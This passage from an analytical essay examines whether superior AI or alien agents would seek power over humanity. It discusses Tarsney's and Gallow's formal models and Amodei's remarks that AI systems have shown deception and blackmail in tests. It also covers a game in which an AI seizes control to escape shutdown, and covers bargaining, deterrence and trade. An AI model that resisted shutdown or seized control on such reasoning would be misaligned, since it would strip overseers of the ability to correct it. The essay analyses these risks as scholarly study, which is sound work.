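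Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would produce a mugger, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to commit a crime, even though most shuffles of the longer list would rank a crime highest. The objection is convincing for Thorstad himself. Whether it carries over to AI depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's, a question that shuffling goals cannot settle.

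### Tarsney's random agents

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney bases the argument on weaker assumptions. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. Unlike the agents in Turner's model, it need not add up rewards over time.

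A lottery here assigns a probability to each outcome, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. At any point in the tree, the agent's possible strategies give it a set of available lotteries, and the agent has more power when that set is larger.

Tarsney represents our ignorance by giving the agent a random utility function, subject to three conditions:

- No outcome gets special treatment, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged.
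- No range of utility functions is ruled out in advance.
- The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

He then asks how a random agent would choose between a position with more power and one with less. Power converges weakly if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, strictly if it is more likely to choose more, and absolutely if it chooses more with probability 1. The answer has to hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the conditions, and it depends on what we mean by a larger set of lotteries.

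| Type of power | A position has more power than another if | How strongly it converges |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | strictly |
| Interiority | its set extends beyond the other set in every direction | absolutely |
| Permuted inclusion | it would pass the inclusion test after we relabel the outcomes | weakly |
| Permuted interiority | it would pass the interiority test after we relabel the outcomes | strictly |

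With inclusion, the agent can never do worse by choosing more power, because every lottery in the smaller set is still available. But if none of the extra lotteries is better, the agent is indifferent and may choose either set, so it is not certain to choose more power. With interiority, the larger set always contains something better, because the agent can take the best lottery from the smaller set and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Extra money, energy or computing power would have roughly this effect if it made the agent better at everything.

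Relabelling makes the comparison fairer, since having power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can reach, but it also weakens the result. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. One branch leads to a single lottery over them, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch has more options, and it contains the first branch's lottery if we swap the names of the first two outcomes. Yet agents are no more likely to choose it. The extra option only shifts probability from the first outcome to the second, so an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will still take the first branch. An agent with the opposite preference will take the second branch, and the two preferences are equally likely.

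Several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists follow because achieving them keeps an agent's existing options and adds others. A surviving agent can do nothing, which leaves the chances of each outcome the same, or nearly the same, as if it had been destroyed, and it can also choose to act. Free information works the same way, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for resources is less certain, as Tarsney admits, because few resources help with every possible end.

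Gallow thinks results of this sort are too easy to get. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful, but so are birthday candles if having them requires no sacrifice, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will seek birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for cases where gaining power requires a sacrifice, because an agent that strictly prefers the stronger position will accept at least some small risk to reach it. He concedes that real choices almost always involve giving something up, so inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly.

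### Why no complete ranking of power exists

Tarsney proves that no single scale can rank every position by power in a way that lets us predict that an unknown agent would choose the higher-ranked one. His proof works with three or more outcomes, and using four keeps the fractions simple.

An agent must choose between two kinds of influence over outcomes A, B, C and D. It can remove any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Or it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. Which kind of influence gives the agent more power?

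Suppose an agent is easy to please, giving three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. It would rather remove the bad outcome than raise the probability of a good one to 1/2. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising a good one gives it 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, because the bad outcome still has a 1/6 chance of happening.

An agent that is hard to please might have a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest. Removing one of the bad outcomes gives it an expected utility of 1/3, and raising the probability of the good one gives it 1/2, so it prefers the second option.

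Either kind of agent could make up most of the population without favouring any outcome in advance, since the one bad outcome (or the one good outcome) is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. Tarsney's conditions rule out a population made up entirely of one kind, but they allow one that comes as close as we like. So our scale fails for a population that is nearly all hard to please if it ranks removing above raising, and for one that is nearly all easy to please if it ranks raising above removing. Ranking them equal also fails, because both populations would then have to split evenly, and neither does.

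For four outcomes the comparison reduces to a simple rule. An agent prefers to raise when

$$u_{\text{best}} + u_{\text{worst}} > u_{\text{second}} + u_{\text{third}}$$

and prefers to remove when the inequality runs the other way. If we draw each utility independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the two cases are equally likely, so even a full description of how the goals arise gives us a coin toss. Some agents mainly want protection from disaster, while others want help in reaching one rare prize, and no general idea of "more power" covers both.

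### Near-absolute power

The ambiguity disappears when power is absolute, meaning that an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can choose its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better for it, whatever its goals. Both agents in the four-outcome example would get an expected utility of 1. Nobody will ever have power that complete, but Tarsney shows that small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

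How much an agent would risk to get it depends on how well it could do otherwise. The easy-to-please agent could already get an expected utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome, so absolute power would add nothing. The hard-to-please agent would go from 1/2 to 1. Suppose an agent can expect a utility of $s$ if it leaves things as they are, about 1 if a bid for near-absolute power succeeds, and $f$ if the bid fails. With a chance $p$ of success, the bid is worth making when

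$$p + (1-p)f > s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

If failure is worth nothing to the agent ($f = 0$), the bid raises its expected utility whenever the chance of success is greater than $s$. The hard-to-please agent would need a better than even chance of success. An agent that expects a utility of only 1/10 without the bid would act on an 11 per cent chance.

A large lead in computing power raises $p$. Tarsney contrasts an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power with one in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people have no hope of that and trying is risky. In the crowded world, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what the AI will do. The prediction that it will seek power is strongest when the imbalance is greatest, which is also when the weaker party can do least about it.

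But seeking power need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power requires an agent to disempower others.

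The answer seems to differ between AI and extraterrestrials. An AI that runs on other people's chips can't have near-absolute power while those people can switch it off, so it could gain that power only by taking away some of ours. An old extraterrestrial civilisation that we couldn't obstruct would already have whatever power over us it wanted, so it would gain almost no options by conquering us. It might still want our planet or want to remove a future rival, but those motives don't follow from the general usefulness of power. So this part of the argument applies best to an agent that is strong enough to have a good chance of winning but still depends on people who could stop it.

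### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but finds much less reason to expect it to seek power. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. He assumes that we expect Sia to like every possible way the world could go equally. He also assumes that Sia is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same margin, and that knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. Then in any one-off decision, however elaborate, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, even if one of the acts is seizing control of the Earth.

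Three biases appear when a decision has more options or several stages. On a slightly stronger assumption about how the desires vary, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Sia is also likely to preserve its present desires in many decisions. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them and certainly end up with $a$. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if all three are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

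The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In a game that offers five prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one, the first prize has only a one in five chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia will wait four times out of five.

Gallow argues that this last bias differs from power-seeking, though it sounds similar. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing on leads to more possible choices, a Sia that settles on a whole plan in advance and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. A bias towards later choices is therefore not a bias towards survival. Gallow also doubts that removing humanity would give Sia more choices, since other people tend to force decisions on us.

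Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who asks people to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to hear 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably hear neither. Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because the money isn't worth the time to him. An AI that wanted only to fetch you some milk as quickly as possible would be foolish to conquer the world first, because that would delay the milk.

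Gallow and Tarsney get such different results mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agents can reach the same outcome by different routes and don't mind which, while Gallow lets Sia care about the route. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to conquer anybody. Once the route is part of the outcome, two different choices never lead to the same lottery, so one choice's set of lotteries can never include the other's. Tarsney concedes that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough.

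Gallow is right that real agents can care how they get what they want, but his random desires make the route matter as much as the result. Knowing how much Sia likes a world with a trillion paperclips doesn't help us predict how much it likes an almost identical world in which it paused for a second along the way. An agent like that hardly has goals in the ordinary sense. Companies want to build AI systems that get results, and Tarsney's coarser description probably fits those systems better. Gallow's biases seem a fair estimate when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but they understate what we should expect once we know that it cares mostly about results.

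### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad splits the argument into three claims that its defenders tend to run together:

1. **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

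Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So the second claim doesn't follow from the first for agents with conflicting goals. The step to the third claim is even harder to justify. Most of us want to be paid, few of us would rob a bank, and hardly anyone is trying to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most normal people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

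Tarsney's proofs are consistent with all of this. A utility function can include a concern for other people, and an agent with that concern doesn't get a larger set of lotteries by robbing a bank, because it gives up every outcome in which it hasn't robbed one. The proofs establish roughly the second claim, for cases where one position clearly has more power. The result on near-absolute power comes closest to the third, but it is about having such power, and an agent with scruples might refuse to do what is needed to get it. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh any gain. He adds that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than a fondness for it, so on balance the tendency to seek power should remain.

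Thorstad would answer that we do know something about an AI's goals. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about what happens to people. Misalignment alone isn't enough, since an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He thinks an AI that understands our language and morals so well is unlikely to interpret an instruction so literally.

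His test is good evidence that the model understood the problem. It's much weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because an agent that knew what we wanted to hear and didn't care about it would give the same answer, and the orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent. Still, Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he seems to be right about that. Tarsney says he hasn't defended the further premises the argument needs: that developers couldn't be confident that training had removed the tendency, and that an AI with superhuman abilities that valued power would be a catastrophic risk. He isn't sure that the first will turn out to be true.

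### Amodei's middle position

Amodei, an AI developer, rejects the opposing views on this question. Some people think a takeover can't happen because developers train AI to do as it is told, so it has no more source for a murderous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei replies that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour that nobody asked for, much of it in laboratory tests, and that training them is more like growing something than building it.

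Others think a takeover is inevitable. As Amodei describes their reasoning, developers train an AI on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them, so the AI learns a general habit of seeking power and applies it to the world. This is a better argument than counting reward functions because it describes a process that could produce the motive, so Thorstad's point about shuffled values doesn't apply to it. Amodei objects that its proponents mistake a vague story about incentives for a proof. He says that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such neat stories turn out to be wrong.

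He especially doubts that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. According to Anthropic's research, models pick up a wide range of human-like motives and personalities from the text they learn from. Later training mostly selects among these, and it can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. Such a model need not work out its methods from its goals alone, which is the step in the standard argument that leads to power-seeking.

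Amodei accepts a version of the worry that does not depend on a theorem. AI systems behave strangely for many reasons, and some of that behaviour will be persistent and focused, and some will be destructive. An AI might absorb too many stories about machines that rebel, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to beat the other players. It might also seek power because it has picked up the personality of a villain, without any thought of what the power is for. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk that will be hard to deal with.

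This gives premise 3 some support even if instrumental convergence is weak, but it makes the premise depend on a different source of danger. In Tarsney's model, the danger comes from goals that are ordinary except that they are indifferent to us, whereas in most of Amodei's examples something goes wrong in training. Amodei's version doesn't apply to extraterrestrials, because they weren't trained on our science fiction.

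### How far theory can take the argument

In theory, an intelligent agent need not be kind, and an agent with a harmless-sounding goal may still do harm. Theory also gives us reason to expect an agent to seek nearly complete control if it cares mainly about results, would be badly off without control, has a good chance of succeeding and has no strong objection to the means. If people stand in the way, it will be trying to take power from them.

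Theory can't establish how many agents meet those conditions. Tarsney uses random agents to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, but real agents get their goals from processes such as evolution, upbringing or training. He rightly remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about, but his proofs don't establish that or any other probability for the AI systems that companies are building. Someone could accept all of these theorems and still put the probability of premise 3 at 5 per cent or 90 per cent, depending on what they think training does to an AI's values.

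## Would a stronger agent attack a weaker one out of fear?

A superior agent that wanted nothing from us might still attack because it feared what we could do to it later. The claim quoted earlier from Naudé, that a civilisation able to destroy another will do so, assumes this motive. The motive requires few assumptions about the agent's goals, since surviving helps achieve most goals. States also attack each other out of fear, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why frightened states fight when they could make a deal.

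### The puzzle of war

War destroys things that both sides want. Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why the two sides don't skip the fighting and agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have given them. In his example, two players have $100 to divide. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, and both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30.

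The same holds when the sides are unequal. Suppose side A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer peace to war if A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

There is always a deal that both sides would prefer to war, because war always causes losses, if the stakes can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling. Thrones are hard to divide, but rulers can often offer something else in compensation. Princes used to buy and sell land, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

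Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. One is hidden information. If both players in the $100 game are certain they would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split can give both that much. They can't both be right, so an honest exchange of information would help. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and a side that proves its strength by revealing its battle plan may lose the plan's advantage. Hidden information can also lead a weak party into a war it expects to lose. Fearon suggests that the Finns and the Chechens may have fought much larger opponents partly to show that they would be hard to subdue.

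The other reason is that a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, which is known as the commitment problem. Suppose two sides have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. War costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only 10 per cent next year.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120. If it waits, a war next year would be worth 0.1 × $100 − $20 = −$10, so it would have to accept whatever the other side offered, even nothing. Peace therefore guarantees it at most this year's $100, so it attacks. The rising side expects only 0.3 × $200 − $20 = $40 from a war now. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining side $130 and the rising side $70, but the rising side would have to hand over $30 next year, when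 nobody could force it to.

The declining side in this example fears the terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not an attack. Fearon applies this to the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States had no reason to expect Iraq to invade it, but if Iraq had controlled much of the region's oil, it could have driven a much harder bargain.

Two sides also can't credibly commit to peace when striking first greatly improves the odds of winning. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust a promise of peace, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a dead man can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that states have ever faced this problem in its pure form. European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage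 of attacking first. He thinks such an advantage is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

Powell (2006) argues that stakes which can't be divided are another commitment problem. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. The model is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting wars.

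### Why humans and AI might fail to make a deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He thinks both of Fearon's failures are unusually likely in this case.

Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought each other, so neither side would have past wars to learn from, and the weapons would be unfamiliar. A biological weapon, for example, does nothing to software. An AI's plans also emerge from training, so even its developers may not foresee them.

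Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because both sides could be equally unsure. He therefore gives reasons why they would disagree. An AI might draw different conclusions from the same data, either side might bluff, and people who think of AI as an obedient tool might assume they couldn't lose. Overconfidence on our side alone could be enough. In the $100 game, a player who is certain of victory demands at least $80, and one who correctly expects an even fight demands at least $30. Together they demand more than the $100 available.

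The commitment problem seems even more serious, because AI is improving quickly and Goldstein expects some of the gains to come in sudden jumps. Jumps are especially dangerous because two sides can adjust their terms to a gradual change as it happens, but not to a sudden one. Some disputes would also be about power itself. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger, so either concession changes the two sides' bargaining power in the next negotiation.

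Goldstein also thinks a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides can recognise, such as a border or a ban on attacking civilians, partly because they have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be in our cities. His proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow, more trade, and perhaps a territory for AI, such as Antarctica.

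Goldstein gives good reasons to expect bargaining to fail, although he doesn't estimate how often it would. In his account, however, humanity is the declining side, so it is humanity that has the motive for a preventive war. The AI might strike first because it expects humans to act on that motive.

### A model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a game around this mutual fear. The players are an AI and a human authority. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it works, but people have a probability $p$ of shutting it down for good in any period. It values a reward in the next period at $\gamma$ times the same reward now, so a patient AI has a $\gamma$ close to 1. It can also seize control, which costs it $C$ and that period's reward but ends the threat of shutdown. The AI's gain from seizing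 control is

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C\right) - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The part in brackets is what the AI gets from a takeover, and the last term is what it can expect if it keeps working under human control. For a patient AI ($\gamma = 0.99$) with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period, these are $99 - C$ and 50.25. The AI therefore gains from a takeover if the reward it loses in carrying it out, $C$, is less than 48.75 periods' worth. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10 per cent risk, that limit falls to about 3.7.

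People choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Both do well | People suffer a catastrophe and the AI gets the value of a takeover |
| **People strike first** | People lose the AI's help and the AI gets nothing | Both do badly |

Peace is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Saklakov finds that this requires $\Delta$ to be negative. If $\Delta$ is positive, an AI that people trust will attack them, so people who understand its incentives shut it down first, and an AI that expects this may as well fight. He argues that peace is also unstable when $\Delta$ is zero, because the AI loses nothing by betraying people. Keeping the peace requires making takeover unattractive to the AI, for example by giving it values that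 weigh very heavily against harming people.

Saklakov's result depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the patient AI in the example would need about a 51 per cent chance of success ($50.25/99$), even if trying had no other downside.

He also keeps $p$ fixed whatever people decide. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, $p$ would be zero. Working under human control would then be worth 100 to the patient AI and a takeover at most 99, so it would have no reason to fight. In this model, then, the AI would take over only out of fear of us, and a believable promise never to use the off switch would remove that fear. But we can't easily make such a promise believable, and it would be reckless to make it to an AI that might have other reasons to seize control.

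### The dark forest

The extraterrestrial version of the argument, the dark forest hypothesis, takes its name from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*. Liu compares civilisations to armed hunters moving through a forest at night. A hunter who finds someone else shoots, because waiting to learn who it is could be fatal. The hypothesis offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. It holds that we see none because the surviving civilisations are hiding.

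Naudé explains that the hypothesis has two main assumptions. The first is a "chain of suspicion", in which no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions and distance makes it very hard to find out. If we sent a question to a planet 50 light years away, we would wait a century for the answer. The second is a "technology explosion", in which a backward civilisation suddenly overtakes a more advanced one. A civilisation that looks harmless when we send our question may be able to destroy us by the time we hear the reply. Together, these assumptions create both the hidden information and the commitment problem of Fearon's model, and remove most opportunities to negotiate.

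The second assumption is strongest for civilisations that travel at nearly the speed of light, because time passes more slowly for them than for everybody else. In an example from *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a year in the galaxy lasts less than an hour aboard a fast vessel. At that rate, another civilisation could make a century of technological progress in what the travellers experience as less than five days. Such travellers would have a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes that destroy possible enemies before they become dangerous (the Berserker hypothesis).

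Naudé illustrates the case for striking first with a game adapted from Yasser. An alien civilisation that has noticed Earth gains something by destroying us. If it holds back, it gains nothing at best, and at worst we destroy it. Striking is the better choice because the game includes no cost of attack and no risk that the attack will fail or attract attention. A more complete comparison would say that a strike makes sense roughly when

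$$q \times s > e + k$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the neighbour would otherwise destroy the attacker, and $s$ is the chance that a strike would prevent this. The chance that the strike leads to the attacker's own destruction is $e$, and $k$ is the attacker's other losses from the strike, as a fraction of the value of survival. If $e$ and $k$ are both zero, any suspicion at all justifies an attack. But if $q$ is 1 per cent and $s$ is 90 per cent, a strike is worthwhile only if $e$ and $k$ add up to less than 0.9 per cent.

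There are good reasons to think $e$ is above zero. Survivors on a second planet or a distant ship could retaliate. Naudé accepts that a strike might reveal the attacker's location. Hiding may not work for long anyway. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that whatever gives a civilisation its abilities takes up space and gives off some heat, so others can in principle detect it.

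Dam mainly objects that no civilisation can know who else is watching. He examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, and ten assume a fixed list of players. He then works out a case that should favour an attack. A neighbour is certain to attack in every later period, each attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying its target, and a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour. An agent that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

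Even here, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the agent puts the chance that somebody unseen will act at no more than about 44.5 per cent. With 200 later periods instead of two, the threshold falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the threshold, the better choice depends on what the unseen agents would do, since they might punish the attacker or attack an agent that held back. Dam therefore shows that two-player games can't establish the dark forest conclusion. He doesn't prove that striking is a mistake, and without further assumptions his result is also a problem for confident arguments for peace.

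Dam also describes an argument by Jebari and Asker that finding one civilisation nearby should make us less afraid. If there is one, there are probably many more that we haven't noticed, and something must have kept them from destroying each other. The argument is only suggestive, because we may not have noticed others because they have already been destroyed.

The hypothesis is also weak because it treats striking now and waiting blindly as the only choices. A civilisation that can destroy a planet from light years away could probably send a probe to watch it instead, and let the probe act if the planet became dangerous. That would avoid the long delay that makes suspicion so hard to resolve.

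### Why would an overwhelmingly superior agent be afraid?

The greater the gap in power, the less the stronger agent has to fear from the weaker one as it is now. Goldstein excludes AI that is vastly stronger than humanity, because a bargaining model doesn't fit such an AI any more than it fits people stepping on ant-hills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the online introduction to his paper, similarly argued that working out how ants might negotiate with humans is a small part of the ants' survival problem.

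But we might not stay ants. In a version of Fearon's model that runs over many rounds, the declining side attacks when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

where $p_1$ is the rising side's chance of winning a war now and $p_2$ is its chance from the next round on. The declining side values the next round at $\delta$ times the present one, and war costs it $c$, measured in rounds' worth of everything at stake. If the weaker party will never have any chance of winning, both probabilities are zero and the superior agent has no reason to attack. But if $\delta$ is 0.9 and the weaker party's chance is about to rise from zero to just 5 per cent, an attack pays even if it costs as much as four rounds of everything at stake.

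The model probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the rising side makes all the demands and that one war settles everything for good. The United States once had a nuclear monopoly, for example, but didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Still, under the formula, a large lead removes the motive to attack only if the weaker party can't narrow it. Patience makes the problem worse, since an agent that cares about the distant future will accept greater losses to prevent a distant threat.

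Whether extraterrestrials would attack us out of fear depends on whether technology has a limit. A civilisation that has already reached the limit can't improve further as we catch up, so it has more reason to fear us than one whose lead is still growing. We have no idea which kind is more common.

An AI would have a more specific worry, which is that the people who built it could build another with different goals. The second AI could threaten the first even if people no longer could. Saklakov briefly considers a world with two misaligned AIs and suggests that one might move against humans first to get ahead of the other. He offers no theorem for this case, but the motive is plausible when several companies own enough chips to train a rival and no lead lasts long.

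That fear gives an AI a reason to control us, but not necessarily to kill us. To prevent a rival, it would need to control the chip factories and large data centres, or at least know what everybody was running on them. Killing billions of people would be a wasteful way to do this, especially if the AI still needed some of them to keep the electricity on. But people who could no longer build or run advanced computers without permission would have lost much of their power, probably for good.

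### Deterrence and surrender

The weaker party might try to deter an attack, even if it couldn't win, by threatening enough damage to make leaving it alone the better choice. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that this protection weakens as AI grows, because deterrence depends on the damage as a fraction of what the AI can produce. Losing ten data centres would be serious for an AI that has twenty but minor for one that has ten thousand.

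Building a deterrent can also provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. Goldstein's examples of wars over a coming shift in power include Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor in Iraq, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The danger is greatest while the weaker party is still building its deterrent, because the stronger party can see it coming but doesn't yet have to fear it. This is a reason for humans to keep an existing means of control over an AI, such as the ability to cut off its electricity, rather than try to create a new one after the AI has become more powerful than they are.

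If deterrence fails, the weaker party may still avoid war by giving in. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes a settlement between two imaginary states, Strongland and Weakville, in which each gets a share roughly in proportion to its military strength. When the gap is wide enough, Weakville may get nothing. Suppose Strongland has a 95 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the value at stake by going to war. Weakville can expect 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 from fighting, so it would rather hand over everything than resist.

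A low rate of war between very unequal states therefore doesn't show that strong states are safe neighbours. Weak states may have conceded whatever the strong ones wanted without a fight, and a list of wars wouldn't include those cases. To know how much danger the weaker side was in, we would also need to know what it gave up. If an AI that feared a rival demanded our most advanced chips, and we expected to lose any fight over them, we might hand them over peacefully and have even less to bargain with the next time.

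## Would a stronger agent gain more by trading than by taking?

A stronger agent can get what a weaker party already has without a fight if that party surrenders. But it may also want things the weaker party has yet to make, which it can't seize in advance. Several economists and legal scholars therefore expect even a selfish superior agent to trade with us. If they are right, premise 4 fails whatever the agent's values are, because the agent would gain more by trading with us than by robbing us.

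### Why a better worker still hires help

Economists argue that an agent that does every job better than we do can still have a reason to employ us, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage at a job if it gives up less of something else to do it than the other party would, even if it does the job badly.

Suppose an AI wants to solve as many mathematical problems as it can, and its computers need 10 repairs a day. In a day it can solve 100 problems, or carry out 20 repairs, or do some of each. The people of a nearby town can solve one problem a day or carry out 10 repairs, and they have 5 repairs of their own to do. The AI is better at both jobs. But each repair costs the AI the chance to solve 5 problems, and costs the town only a tenth of a problem. Both sides gain if the town sells repairs at any price in between. At a price of one solved problem per repair,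 they end the day with all their repairs done and the following numbers of solved problems:

| | AI | Town |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 0.5 |
| The town sells 5 repairs | 70 | 5 |

A cleverer AI would gain even more from the deal. If it could solve 1,000 problems a day, doing a repair itself would take time in which it could have solved 50.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a similar example of an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and hires people to maintain its servers in exchange for something like a vaccine formula. Since there are infinitely many primes, the AI always has something better to do than maintenance. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on the same grounds that most people could still have well-paid jobs after AI surpasses them at everything, because the total amount of AI will be limited.

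Whether a stronger AI would gain more by trading depends partly on what limits the amount of AI. A busy lawyer hires an accountant because she has only so many hours, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity. An AI short of chips can save them for its own work and pay people to do the rest, since people don't need AI chips to live. But they do need energy, and by assumption the AI can do any job with less of it than they can. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Smith makes the same exception.

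Suppose the AI in the town example could use the town's land and electricity to run more copies of itself. If that increased its capacity by a fifth, it would solve 70 problems a day without the town, as many as it does by trading. With a larger increase, it would do better by taking the town's resources, unless the losses from conquest outweighed the gain. Even if the town cut its prices to the lowest worth accepting, the break-even increase would rise only to about a quarter.

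Comparative advantage guarantees that two parties can gain from trade if both keep what they have, but the stronger party might still prefer to take the other's resources.

### Laws instead of shared values

Human buyers and sellers rarely want the same things, but they trade anyway because property rules and courts stop them from cheating each other. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that having laws all parties accept matters more than having AI that shares our values. In Mohseni's summary of the idea, people could then live on retirement income from what they own. A retired person with savings doesn't have to be useful to anyone, so this arrangement could survive even if human work became worthless.

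It would require AIs to keep respecting the property of people they no longer needed. They would have some reason to if they relied on the same law to deal with each other, because robbing one group of owners might make the others nervous. But a law that protected only AIs might serve them just as well.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein have a more detailed proposal. An AI is currently its developer's property. The developer can delete it or change its goals, and no court will enforce a promise made to it. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their model, each side's payoff is 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

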